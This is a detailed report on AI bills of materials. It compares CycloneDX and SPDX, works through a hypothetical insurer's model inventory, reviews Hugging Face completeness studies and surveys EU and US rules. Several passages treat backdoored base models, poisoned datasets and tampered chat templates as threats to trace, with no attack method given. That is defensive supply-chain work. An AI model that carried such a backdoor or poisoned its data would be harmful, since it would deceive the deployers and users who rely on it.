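Neither list requires a particular file format. CISA names two widely used ones, CycloneDX from the software security foundation OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation. The choice hardly matters for managing vulnerabilities in ordinary packages. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) describes the two as equivalent in features, although they use different vocabularies. They differ more in how they describe models.

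CycloneDX first supported AI in version 1.5, in June 2023, and bills for models in this format are often called ML-BOMs. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives an example bill for an invented text-to-speech model. Its "pedigree" section names the base model and links to that model's own bill. Its model card section lists the task, the architecture, the error rate (3.2 per cent, with a range of 3.0 to 3.5) and notes on limitations and fairness. The training dataset has its own entry, which the model's entry refers to.

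SPDX added support for AI in version 3.0, released in April 2024. That version divides the format into profiles, or sets of fields for particular purposes, including one for AI models and one for datasets. An SPDX bill is a graph in which typed relationships connect models, datasets and packages. According to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, an entry for a model must include a supplier, a version, a download location, a purpose and a release date. SPDX's *AI* profile also requires the licence that the bill's author has concluded applies. Optional fields include energy use and known biases, as well as autonomy, which the G7 agencies left out.

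| | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent of a fine-tuned model | Own section, "pedigree" | Relationship between two items |
| Training data | Separate entry that the model's entry refers to | Separate item with fields for collection, preparation, anonymisation and intended use |
| Training method | Model card fields, such as the type of learning | One free-text field |
| Required content | Very little | Five fields and a licence for each model |
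| Models reached through an API | Entries for services | No service profile until version 3.1 |
| Status | Ecma standard since December 2025 | ISO draft; the published ISO standard dates from 2021 and predates the AI profile |

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires a file to state the format's name and version, but even a serial number is optional. A program that checks only whether a CycloneDX file is valid could therefore accept one with almost no information about the model. SPDX requires more, but an author can still fill a required field with a useless value.

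Free text is hard for software to query in both formats. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field, for example, can hold the training data, algorithms and evaluation results in one passage, so the insurer would need software that interprets prose to find every model trained with a certain technique. SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* field is also easy to misread. It uses the EU's categories for general product safety, so a "high" rating there doesn't mean that the system is "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act.

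Safronov and colleagues, who propose a rival scheme, criticise how CycloneDX and SPDX describe data. They argue that CycloneDX lists datasets without showing how they relate or what each was for, so a reader may not be able to tell training data from test data. They also object that SPDX treats datasets as static files, with no fields for their role or provenance. This second criticism seems too harsh, since SPDX's dataset profile has fields for origin, collection process and intended use.

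*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared bill-of-materials formats with the security evidence its own framework collects. As of October 2025, SPDX 3.0 covered more of that evidence than CycloneDX 1.6. Neither had dedicated fields for whether a model file is safe to load, quantisation, adapters, tokenizer integrity, or the results of security tests on the running model. These gaps matter more than missing licence details because the attacks of 2026 exploited the loading code, configuration and templates around the weights.

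### How the SPDX profiles came about

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers designed the AI and dataset profiles. A working group formed in 2021 and met for an hour a week. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, only 20 of whom had attended more than six. The group considered 103 possible fields, many of them from existing templates for documenting models. It settled on 20 for models and 18 for datasets, and made few of them compulsory. The group accepted 16 of the 20 changes proposed during a year of public consultation.

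The group tried to capture every detail in its early drafts, but practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such records. A full bill for a self-driving car could have taken up several gigabytes. The group therefore simplified the drafts, for example by replacing a catalogue of possible biases with one field for biases the developer already knows about.

Rajbahadur and colleagues then tested the result in four ways:

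- They compared it with laws and standards. The fields could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information that two articles of the EU AI Act require. The exception was the list of parties involved in testing.
- They drew 46 requirements from eight studies, grouped around uses that a team convened by CISA had identified. The fields could represent all 46.
- They interviewed ten practitioners who had not been in the working group, and didn't show them the proposed fields. The fields covered everything the interviewees asked for except configuration and deployment, which the group postponed to version 3.1.
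- At a large software company, staff found that the fields covered the company's checklists for ethics and legal review. Automatic tools could fill in 40 per cent of the fields for models from outside suppliers.

The first two tests are weaker evidence than their scores suggest. The people who designed or wrote about the standard did the matching, although others reviewed some of it. The tests are also easy to pass because a free-text field, such as one labelled "comment", can represent almost any requirement. Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge that part of the good match with medical-device rules comes from such fields, and that these fields may limit automation. The fourth test is more informative because it shows that, even with automatic tools, someone would have to find the other 60 per cent of the fields by hand. It doesn't measure how often people actually fill them in.

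### A bill for the insurer's assistant

The bill below describes the insurer's assistant, with invented names, versions and shortened hashes. The base model is Heron-8B, from the developer Heron Labs. A real bill would be a file in one of the two formats and list hundreds of packages.

| No. | Component | Producer | Version | Hash | Relationships and notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Policy Assistant | The insurer | 2.3 | – | Contains 2, 6, 7 and 8 |
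| 2 | Assistant weights, 4-bit | The insurer | 2.3 | 91c4… | Quantised from 3 |
| 3 | Assistant weights, full precision | The insurer | 2.3 | 5d07… | Fine-tuned from 4, using 5 |
| 4 | Heron-8B | Heron Labs | Revision 7be2 | a3f1… | Training data unknown |
| 5 | Customer questions and answers | The data vendor | March 2026 | c88e… | No personal data, according to the vendor |
| 6 | vLLM | vLLM project | 0.12.1 | 4be1… | Has its own list of dependencies |
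| 7 | System prompt and chat template | The insurer | 14 | 0f39… | Tells the assistant how to behave |
| 8 | Container image | The image's supplier | 5.1 | e2d6… | Has its own list of dependencies |

Suppose Heron Labs discovers a backdoor in revision 7be2, withdraws it and publishes its hash. The insurer wants to know which of its products contain the model. It searches its servers for the published hash, a3f1…, and finds nothing, because the assistant runs the quantised file, whose hash is 91c4….

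Searching the bills works better. The software first finds every entry with the hash a3f1…, which here is component 4. It then looks for anything derived from that entry or containing it, and repeats the search with each new result until it finds nothing more, moving from component 4 to 3, then to 2, then to the assistant. Morgan Lewis cites this kind of search as a reason to keep such bills, whether the problem is a compromised model or a tainted dataset. If the data vendor admitted that its March file was poisoned, the same search would start at component 5.

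Three of the insurer's other products also use Heron-8B, but engineers recorded it less carefully.

| Product | How the model got in | Result of the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims summariser | Adapter on a copy that a stranger uploaded under another name | Found by hash, missed by name |
| Staff helpdesk | Ready-made quantised copy; the bill names the parent but gives no hash for it | Found by name, missed by hash |
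| Email writer | Merged model from the hub with no recorded parent | Missed |

So the insurer should search by both name and hash, and expect the name search to return some products that use unaffected revisions. Even then, it can't conclude that the email writer is safe. CISA's rule that a missing entry means a missing component works for packages, because tools can usually find a package in a finished product. A model's parent may leave no trace that such a tool could read, so for models the rule holds only if every entry records a parent or states that it has none. To find out, the insurer would have to ask whoever merged the email writer's model, or run one of the statistical tests for ancestry.

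The choice of fields also affects the search. In the CycloneDX example, the base model appears only in the pedigree section and has no hash. An engineer who copied the example would need to add a hash and make sure her search tool checked the pedigree section as well as the main list of components.

After finding the affected products, a company still has to decide what to do with them. For ordinary software, CISA recommends combining SBOMs with security advisories, in which a producer can state that its product contains a vulnerable library but isn't at risk. That assurance is much harder to give for a fine-tuned model, because a backdoor in the base model may survive fine-tuning. Unless Heron Labs publishes the trigger so that the insurer can test the assistant with it, the cautious course is to withdraw the assistant and rebuild it from another base model.

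### Models behind an API

Suppose the insurer instead sends each customer's question through an API to a model that runs on a provider's computers. The insurer has no weights to hash. Under the G7 list, it can still record the model's name, version and producer, list the API in its description of data flows, and mark the hash as unknown. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), which defines CycloneDX 1.7, covers services as well as files. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a planned profile for services that includes subscription terms, deployment settings and security monitoring.

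Nearly everything in such an entry comes from the provider. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, the insurer's bill becomes inaccurate without anyone at the insurer noticing. CISA recommends a new bill for every version of a product, but concedes that hosted software changes so often that this could overwhelm both the provider and the customer. It suggests that providers could supply snapshots automatically, and leaves any extra fields for hosted software to future work. Until then, the insurer can use its bills to identify which products call a provider's model, but not which weights produced a given past response.

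### Agents with changing tools and prompts

If the insurer lets its assistant look up claims and send emails, the assistant becomes an agent whose behaviour depends on its tools and prompts as much as on its weights. Staff may edit a prompt several times a week. CycloneDX can represent configurations as components, so the insurer can treat each prompt as a file with a version and a hash, as in component 7. Comparing that hash with the hash of the running copy would reveal an edit like the one that turned Mir2k's harmless chat templates into an attack.

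Tools are harder to list because an outside company may run them and change them without notice. Some agents can also find new tools while they work. A bill can list the tools an agent is allowed to use at release, or the directory in which it searches for them, but not the tools it will later choose. To find out what an agent did on a given day, the insurer needs a separate log of its actions.

Rajbahadur and colleagues say that adapting the SPDX specification to software built on large models is "now urgent". They plan fields for an agent's identity and capabilities, for links between datasets and prompts, and for the history of fine-tuning. SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate of version 3.1 in January and warned that features might still change. According to Bennet, the scope of the second candidate includes agent security. As of 12 October 2026, SPDX's *News & Announcements*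 included nothing about that candidate. CycloneDX has also announced a version 2.0 with threat models and features for coding agents.

### Secret training data

Developers often refuse to disclose what they trained a model on, because the mixture is valuable or disclosure might invite lawsuits. CISA lets a bill's author withhold information if she says so and gives customers a way to ask about anything relevant to security. Customers may then treat the bill as incomplete. CycloneDX 1.7 added features for controlling who may receive a bill, so a developer could give a fuller version to selected customers.

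Whether an entry should be "unknown" or "withheld" depends on who writes the bill, so the distinction can be lost along the chain. Heron Labs knows its training data and would write "withheld". The insurer doesn't know it and correctly writes "unknown", so a customer reading the insurer's bill can't tell that Heron Labs could have answered. The insurer could avoid this by linking to Heron Labs' own bill. Sometimes nobody has the answer. Rajbahadur and colleagues point out that the sources of even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known image datasets, aren't fully disclosed.

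A hash is a partial solution, because it ties the developer to one dataset without revealing it. But the insurer can't use it to check whether the data includes a file known to be poisoned, because the hash of the whole mixture doesn't match the hash of any one part. Separate hashes for each source would allow that check but reduce secrecy, because anyone could hash a public dataset, compare the results and learn that the developer had used it.

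Regulators can also inspect bills of materials without requiring companies to submit them routinely. The US Commerce Department proposed that makers of internet-connected vehicles file one each year, according to Morgan Lewis. Companies objected that the information was sensitive. Under the final rule, companies instead certify that they have checked their suppliers and keep the evidence, which may be a bill of materials, in case the department asks for it.

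## How complete are AI bills of materials, and who uses them?

The insurer can fill in most of a bill of materials for its own assistant, but it depends on the publisher's disclosures for any model it downloads. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models. The average bill scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and this score overstates how complete the bills are.

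### How the score works

The researchers collected the records of 2,942,466 public models. They kept those with more than 100 downloads, about 3 per cent of the total, because generating a bill for every model would have taken too much computing power and exceeded the hub's request limits. They then ran each model through OWASP's AIBOM Generator, a free tool that reads a model's repository and records what it finds in the CycloneDX format. The bills were therefore made by outsiders from public pages rather than issued by the models' publishers.

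The tool also grades each bill. It sorts the fields into five categories and gives each category a maximum number of points, its weight:

*points for a category = fields filled ÷ fields in the category × weight*

| Category | Examples | Weight | Average share filled | Average points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required fields | Format, serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | Purpose, supplier, autonomy | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
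| Component basics | Name, version, licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | Training data, limitations, intended use | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | Links to the download page, source code and paper | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57. The tool then deducts 10 per cent if two or three fields it classes as critical are missing, and 20 per cent if four or more are. It also deducts 5 per cent if at least five "important" fields are missing. The averages suggest that a typical bill lost only the 5 per cent, which lowers the score from 57 to about 54.

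A publisher who writes almost nothing still scores about 47, because the tool creates the serial number itself and can take the model's name and web address from the hub. The lowest results in the five categories add up to 49.1 points (20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5), and a 5 per cent deduction leaves 46.6, the lowest score in the sample. The highest score was 68.7, so the average of 54 is only about a third of the way from the worst to the best, and it doesn't mean that publishers documented half of what they should have.

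### What the bills leave out

| Information | Share of bills that include it |
| --- | --- |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, performance metrics | 0% |

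A field can also be filled in without giving any useful information. Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but all except 211 of these descriptions were placeholder text.

Some of these gaps matter much more than others. Many models have no research paper, so a bill that lists none may not be missing anything. But every model has training data, so the 61 per cent of bills that list no dataset must be incomplete. If researchers discovered that a public dataset was poisoned, searching the bills could identify some of the affected models but could not show that the other models were unaffected.

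Erfan and colleagues don't report how many bills included a hash of the weights or named the parent model, the two entries the insurer's search for Heron-8B relied on. The insurer can record a model's name and hash itself when it downloads the files, whatever the publisher discloses, but it can't reconstruct the training data or identify the parent of a model that a stranger has fine-tuned. A low score is therefore a bigger problem for tracing a poisoned dataset than for tracing a base model the insurer downloaded directly.

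The zeros in the last row probably reflect the tool's limits as much as gaps in what publishers document. In *ALOHA*, D’Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) examined the model cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models on the hub and found 699 with a section headed "Uses", 587 with one headed "Intended uses & limitations" and 482 with one headed "Metrics". Some of those sections may be empty, but it is unlikely that all of them are. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

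A program can easily miss what a publisher wrote in a model card, because only part of the card is structured. Software can directly read the block at the top, which has entries such as the licence and the task, but the rest is ordinary text. Hugging Face offers a template for this text, but the template's most common heading, "Model Details", appeared in only 1,808 of the 10,000 cards. Publishers who don't follow the template use headings such as "how to use", "usage" or "intended use", and a program has to work out which of these mean the same thing.

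D'Avino and colleagues studied model card headings to build ALOHA, which they believed was the first bill-of-materials generator for AI available to the public. It maps each part of a model card to a CycloneDX field, then looks up every dataset the publisher named and gives each a separate entry. In a test on 312 models, ALOHA retrieved the essential fields, but they concluded that incomplete and inconsistent cards remained an obstacle. A year later, Erfan and colleagues found much the same in a sample 300 times as large.

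### Which models do better

Models with a research paper have more complete bills of materials. About 65 per cent of these models also name a dataset, compared with 35 per cent of those without a paper. Among models with both a paper and a dataset, 49 per cent of bills describe technical limitations, compared with 7 per cent among models with neither. The paper may not cause the difference, since a team that writes one probably documents its models carefully anyway.

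Oddly, among models with a paper and a dataset, 84 per cent of those without a licence had documented limitations, compared with 37 per cent of those with one. Perhaps a few prolific publishers reused the same card for hundreds of models. Text generators make up 84 per cent of the sample, so the averages mostly describe language models.

The 269 models that reached the top score of 68.7 came mainly from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and IBM's Granite. Many were quantised GGUF copies, but none of the fields that Erfan and colleagues counted covers the settings an outsider needs to rebuild such a copy. A copy can therefore have one of the most complete bills on the hub even if nobody can confirm that it came from the model it names.

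The 97 per cent of models that the study left out would probably score lower. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the model cards of the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher, on a scale of 0 to 5, than those of the 1,000 least downloaded. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which only 14 per cent disclosed their training datasets and 32 per cent specified a licence. Erfan and colleagues reported much higher figures, 39 and 73 per cent, but they used a different method and sampled more popular models, so the difference doesn't show that publishers have improved.

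Strong performance does not reliably indicate good documentation, however. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 7,902 projects on Hugging Face and found that those that documented their evaluations were much more likely to document risks. But the 789 high performers on the hub's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable.

### Why a complete bill can be false

According to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), the generator helped teams to understand "how complete and trustworthy the available documentation is". According to the tool's OWASP page, it analyses and organises whatever information is available and scores how well the publisher has documented the model. That can help teams judge completeness but not trustworthiness, because the process does not compare the publisher's statements with the weights or the training data.

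The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, reused OpenAI's description, so the generator would presumably have given it a bill about as complete as the genuine model's, in which only the supplier's name showed that the copy was fake.

Honest publishers also make mistakes. Stalnaker and colleagues tried to map the relationships among the hub's models and datasets and found that ambiguous references made this harder. If a card gives a model's parent only as "Llama", for example, a reader can't tell which of dozens of models that is. Publishers mostly write their cards by hand, so they can easily introduce errors or leave things out, and a generator will copy any errors into the bill.

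Publishers fill in the licence field most often, but the entry doesn't settle whether a company may use the model. Some open-source licences require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same or compatible terms. Licences written for AI models can add conditions, such as a cap on the number of users of a commercial service or a ban on training competing models with the output. Stalnaker and colleagues compared models' licences with those of their parents, and looked for models that broke naming rules in the parent's licence. *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (2024) found several possible violations by software projects that used models from the hub. If an uploader chooses a licence that the parent's terms don't allow, the entry will still raise the bill's score, but the insurer may be in breach.

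Erfan and colleagues checked 100 bills by hand, but only to confirm that they had recorded the tool's scores correctly. They warn developers not to assume that a bill is complete just because it exists. A complete bill also calls for caution unless somebody has checked its entries, because they may be wrong. Vandendriessche and colleagues' training platform avoids part of this problem by hashing the inputs itself, but only for models trained on it.

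### Offering publishers a free bill

Publishers could improve the bills by adopting and correcting them. In *Are AIBOMs Welcome?*, presented at the software engineering conference EASE in June 2026, Nocera, Romano and colleagues tested whether publishers would do so. They sent 278 pull requests, each containing a ready-made bill, to a sample of popular Hugging Face repositories, whose owners could accept or decline the proposed change. Owners accepted few of the bills, and individuals were more likely to accept than organisations. Few people engaged with the requests, and opinions of AIBOMs were mixed.

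For example, D'Avino, Ahmed and colleagues, members of the same team, told one model owner that they had generated the bill with ALOHA from the owner's model card and some configuration data, and that the owner could easily regenerate it when the model changed. They also asked the owner to complete a three-minute survey on whether AIBOMs were useful. The owner accepted the file, and the researchers later wrote again to ask about the survey.

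The message suggests why others might decline. A bill copied from the owner's card gives the owner no new information and adds another file to keep up to date. A company may also want its lawyers to approve any formal statement about training data, whereas an individual can decide alone. These are guesses, and owners who didn't respond may never have read the request. Owners are also less likely to accept an unsolicited file from strangers than to agree to a paying customer's request, so the experiment shows little about how publishers would respond to buyers.

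Nocera and colleagues expect adoption to begin with individuals and spread upwards, and they call for better tools and targeted campaigns. Some people were already generating their own bills by April 2026, when a counter on the web page of OWASP's generator stood at 3,085, about one bill for every 950 models on the hub. The counter doesn't record how many users were only trying out the tool, or what they did with the result.

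### Who reads the bills

A bill of materials removes risk only when somebody acts on it, for example by finding an affected product sooner or by refusing to buy one. Ordinary SBOMs seem not to have helped in this way during Log4Shell. *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023), also led by Stalnaker, surveyed 138 practitioners and interviewed eight of them. It described SBOMs as an early technology that organisations had not yet adequately adopted, and identified problems with their content, tools and upkeep. Almost no respondents knew of a tool that could generate a bill for an AI system.

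The US Army is one prospective user of AIBOMs. In early 2024, one of its offices asked companies how to produce them for Project Linchpin, its programme for putting AI into intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare systems. *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that the Army wanted to use the bills to assess models for vulnerabilities. The proposed bill had separate parts for software, the model's properties and the history of its data. Evidence from Hugging Face suggests that public pages could have given the Army much of a model's basic identifying information, but very little of its data's history.

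More companies may now be producing ordinary SBOMs. Rubinlake's *AI SBOM Trial* cites a 2026 survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as a sign that regulation is driving adoption. But a company can produce a bill to satisfy a regulator without any customer using it, so adoption figures are weak evidence of use.

Defenders of AIBOMs reply that the bills will be useful only once tools and demand exist. Publishers leave fields empty because buyers don't ask about them, and buyers don't ask because the bills contain too little to be useful. Friedman and Leiserson therefore want policymakers to act on supply and demand together. The tools are improving. Rubinlake lists a commercial catalogue from JFrog for managing a company's models, and an open-source kit from Cisco that compares a model's weights with a database of published fingerprints. A buyer could use such a kit to check the parent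 model named in a bill, which would help with false entries as well as missing ones.

This reply fits the evidence reasonably well, since better tools could fix much of what went wrong with SBOMs during Log4Shell. But the argument is familiar, and SBOMs emerged in the 2010s, according to CyberScoop's *A case for how to shape ‘ingredient lists’ for AI models*, so their supporters have had a decade or more to build the tools and the demand.

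A buyer who insists on a high completeness score gives the publisher a reason to fill in every field, but no reason to do so truthfully. The buyer would do better to ask for a few entries it can check, such as the hash of the weights and the exact revision of the parent model, and to test them before paying.

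## Which laws and buyers require these practices?

A single buyer has little power over a large model developer, but a government can set the same terms for a whole market. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) does this for ordinary software by requiring manufacturers to draw up an SBOM from December 2027. Neither this act nor the EU's AI Act of the same year requires developers to sign a model, produce signed provenance for it or write an AIBOM. In January 2026, by contrast, the White House stopped requiring US federal agencies to collect security statements from their software suppliers.

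| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | From | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of software and connected devices on the EU market | Report attacks and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | The same manufacturers | Draw up an SBOM, vet components, fix vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 | The same |
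| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as pricing health insurance | Keep technical documentation | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the models | Document the model and summarise its training data | 2 August 2025 | The same as for high-risk systems |
| US defence law, section 1513 | Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Department of Defense | Follow security practices that the department chooses | When the department changes its contract rules | Depends on the contract |

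### An SBOM that customers may never see

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and devices containing software that a company supplies commercially in the EU and that can connect to another device or a network. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now Live*, the Act covers manufacturers outside the EU and does not exempt small companies. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 need an SBOM only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date.

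The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format. Like the US list that CISA replaced in 2026, it only has to cover "top-level dependencies", the components the product uses directly. A manufacturer may need a longer list, because it also has to fix vulnerabilities in all the product's components. The European Commission can specify the SBOM's format and contents later.

Customers have no right to see the bill of materials, since the manufacturer decides whether to share it. National authorities can ask for it to check that a product complies, or to study how much a type of product relies on particular open-source components. If another vulnerability like Log4Shell were found, the manufacturer could search its own bill, but its customers would have to wait for its warning unless their contracts entitled them to a copy.

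The Act also does not make clear whether an SBOM must list models. Its definition of an SBOM covers the components in a product's "software elements" and does not mention weights or datasets. A cautious manufacturer that ships a model inside its product would list it, but another could argue that weights are data rather than software.

Signing is an obvious way to meet some of the Act's other requirements. Manufacturers have to protect programs and configuration files from unauthorised changes and distribute updates securely, but can choose how. They also have to exercise "due diligence" when they use other people's components in their products, including free ones. To help them, the Commission may set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess open-source software against the Act. Signed provenance could become part of such a programme, but the Act doesn't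 mention it.

### Which AI products the Act covers

In July 2026 the Commission published guidance on the Act's scope. The guidance is not binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects national authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software they only access remotely.

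If customers use the insurer's assistant through a web page, the Act doesn't apply. If they install a phone app that contains it, the app needs an SBOM. The Act also covers the insurer's servers if the app needs them to perform one of its functions and the insurer designed the software on them or had somebody design it. But if the app sends questions to a model that another company developed independently and runs as a cloud service, the Act doesn't cover that service. A separate EU directive on network security covers medium-sized and large cloud providers, but it regulates how they manage their own risks rather than what goes into each product.

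People who publish free software without making money from it are also outside the Act. This should exempt most hobbyists who share quantised or merged models on Hugging Face. The Act sets lighter rules for "stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy and have to cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities cannot fine them.

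### Reporting within a day

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, including in products they sold before the Act. A severe incident includes anything that has put malicious code into a product or could do so. If an attacker inserted malware into the insurer's app through its release workflow, as happened at TanStack, that would be a severe incident.

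The insurer would then have to do the following:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, send an early warning that states whether it suspects a malicious act.
2. Within 72 hours, send an initial assessment and describe what it has done so far.
3. Within a month of that second report, send a final one that covers the likely cause.

The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Manufacturers submit reports to a national incident response team and to the EU agency ENISA through a website that ENISA opened on the day the duty began. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), companies have to fill in a web form for each event because the first version of the site can't accept reports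 directly from their own software.

The reporting period starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. A company with a poor record of its components may take weeks to discover that it uses a compromised package. The SBOM duty should reduce this delay, but it starts 15 months after the reporting duty. The authorities also cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

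### What developers must document under the AI Act

The AI Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring an AIBOM. Providers must describe the system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and tests. But Friedman and Leiserson point out that the Act does not specifically require an AIBOM. Providers can write the documentation as ordinary prose without hashes, and they can document provenance by describing where the data came from, without a verifiable signature.

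The insurer's question-answering assistant is probably not high-risk, but a system that set premiums for life or health insurance would be. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review. The later of the new dates, August 2028, applies to AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts.

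A high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act can also be a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can then count as meeting those of the AI Act, provided its declaration of conformity shows that the system reaches the AI Act's level of protection. That condition matters because the AI Act explicitly covers the poisoning of training data and pre-trained models, which the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements do not mention. Without it, a company could comply by meeting requirements written for ordinary software, without considering whether someone had tampered with its model's weights.

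Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which other companies adapt to many uses, have had to keep documentation for regulators, give information to the companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission could not fine them for the first year. Developers of open-source models must still publish the summary but are exempt from most of the documentation, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk. The insurer's engineer might learn from the summary that her base model was trained on Common Crawl, but not whether the training data included a particular poisoned page.

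### How the United States dropped its supplier statements

President Biden's executive order of May 2021 led to a rule that federal agencies could use certain software only after obtaining a statement from its producer that the producer followed secure development practices. On the government's standard form, suppliers vouched for their own general practices, whereas under SLSA a build service signs an attestation for one particular file. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the form as a response to SolarWinds and some smaller attacks.

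On 23 January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew the requirement. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and argues that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also says they ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs.

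Agencies still have to keep a full inventory of their software and hardware. They may continue to use the form, and their contracts may require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. For cloud services, OMB advises agencies to ask for an SBOM of the running system. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), the earlier guidance is now a set of optional resources. A supplier may therefore face a strict SBOM clause from one agency and no SBOM request from another.

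OMB's memo gives no evidence that the form failed. But a self-declaration is weak protection against an attack like the one on Orion, because a supplier that doesn't know intruders are in its build system can sign the form in good faith. OMB's criticism applies less to SBOM clauses, which give an agency information it can search.

### Defence contracts and other buyers

The most specific American rule on AI is in the defence budget law that Congress enacted in December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department buys, and then change its contract rules so that contractors follow it. The section defines AI technology to include model weights, source code and the data used in development. The framework has to address data poisoning, counterfeit parts and tampering. Congress didn't mention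 signatures or bills of materials, so whether contractors will need them depends on what the department puts in the framework.

Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report, which was due within 180 days, in June 2026. It also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the requirements to reach contractors partly through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's programme for certifying that contractors protect its data. Section 1512 of the same law separately requires a department-wide policy on AI security, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*.

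Section 1513 contains no fines, but a contractor that accepts a security clause and ignores it takes a legal risk. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 between the Justice Department and companies that accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work to comply. The firm expects the same to happen with AI.

Starting in January 2026, a California law passed in 2024 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Like the EU's summary, it doesn't identify exact files.

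Some private buyers already go further than governments. The payment card industry's security standard requires companies that handle card payments to keep an inventory of the third-party components in any software written specially for them. If the insurer commissioned software to take card payments, it would need this inventory wherever it did business. Friedman and Leiserson see the standard as a model for AI because it requires companies to know what they use without prescribing the form of the record.

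### Advice without penalties

Most of what governments have published about AI supply chains is voluntary, including the G7's list for AI systems and CISA's for software. Agencies from several countries issued guidance on AI supply-chain risks in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, has published guidelines on bills of materials with a section on AI. A standard from the European standards body ETSI sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. None of these carries a fine, but a buyer can make any of them binding by writing it into a contract.

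The EU can also give a standard more force by formally recognising it for the Cyber Resilience Act. If a manufacturer follows that standard, its product is presumed to comply. Manufacturers may use another method, but they must then show that it meets the requirements. If a recognised standard called for signed updates or signed build records, most companies would probably adopt them even if no law mentioned them.

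### A plan for supply and demand

Friedman and Leiserson want the United States and other countries to make AIBOMs compulsory eventually, but they want agreement on the minimum contents of an AIBOM before that. They credit a similar early agreement on SBOMs with helping to shape later standards and regulations. One commercial tracker listed 88 of these by June 2026. Friedman led the US government's SBOM work for years, so he is hardly neutral, but that also makes his caution about an immediate mandate more interesting.

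Their first concern is supply, because nobody has agreed on the minimum contents of an AIBOM. They think the G7 list identifies useful categories, but consider some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They propose that a neutral non-profit bring together developers, buyers, researchers and agencies to agree on a shorter list. Each field would have to be readily available to the supplier, useful in responding to a security problem, and consistent enough for software to process. They suggest starting with 21 candidate fields, such as a model's version, hash, origin and lineage.

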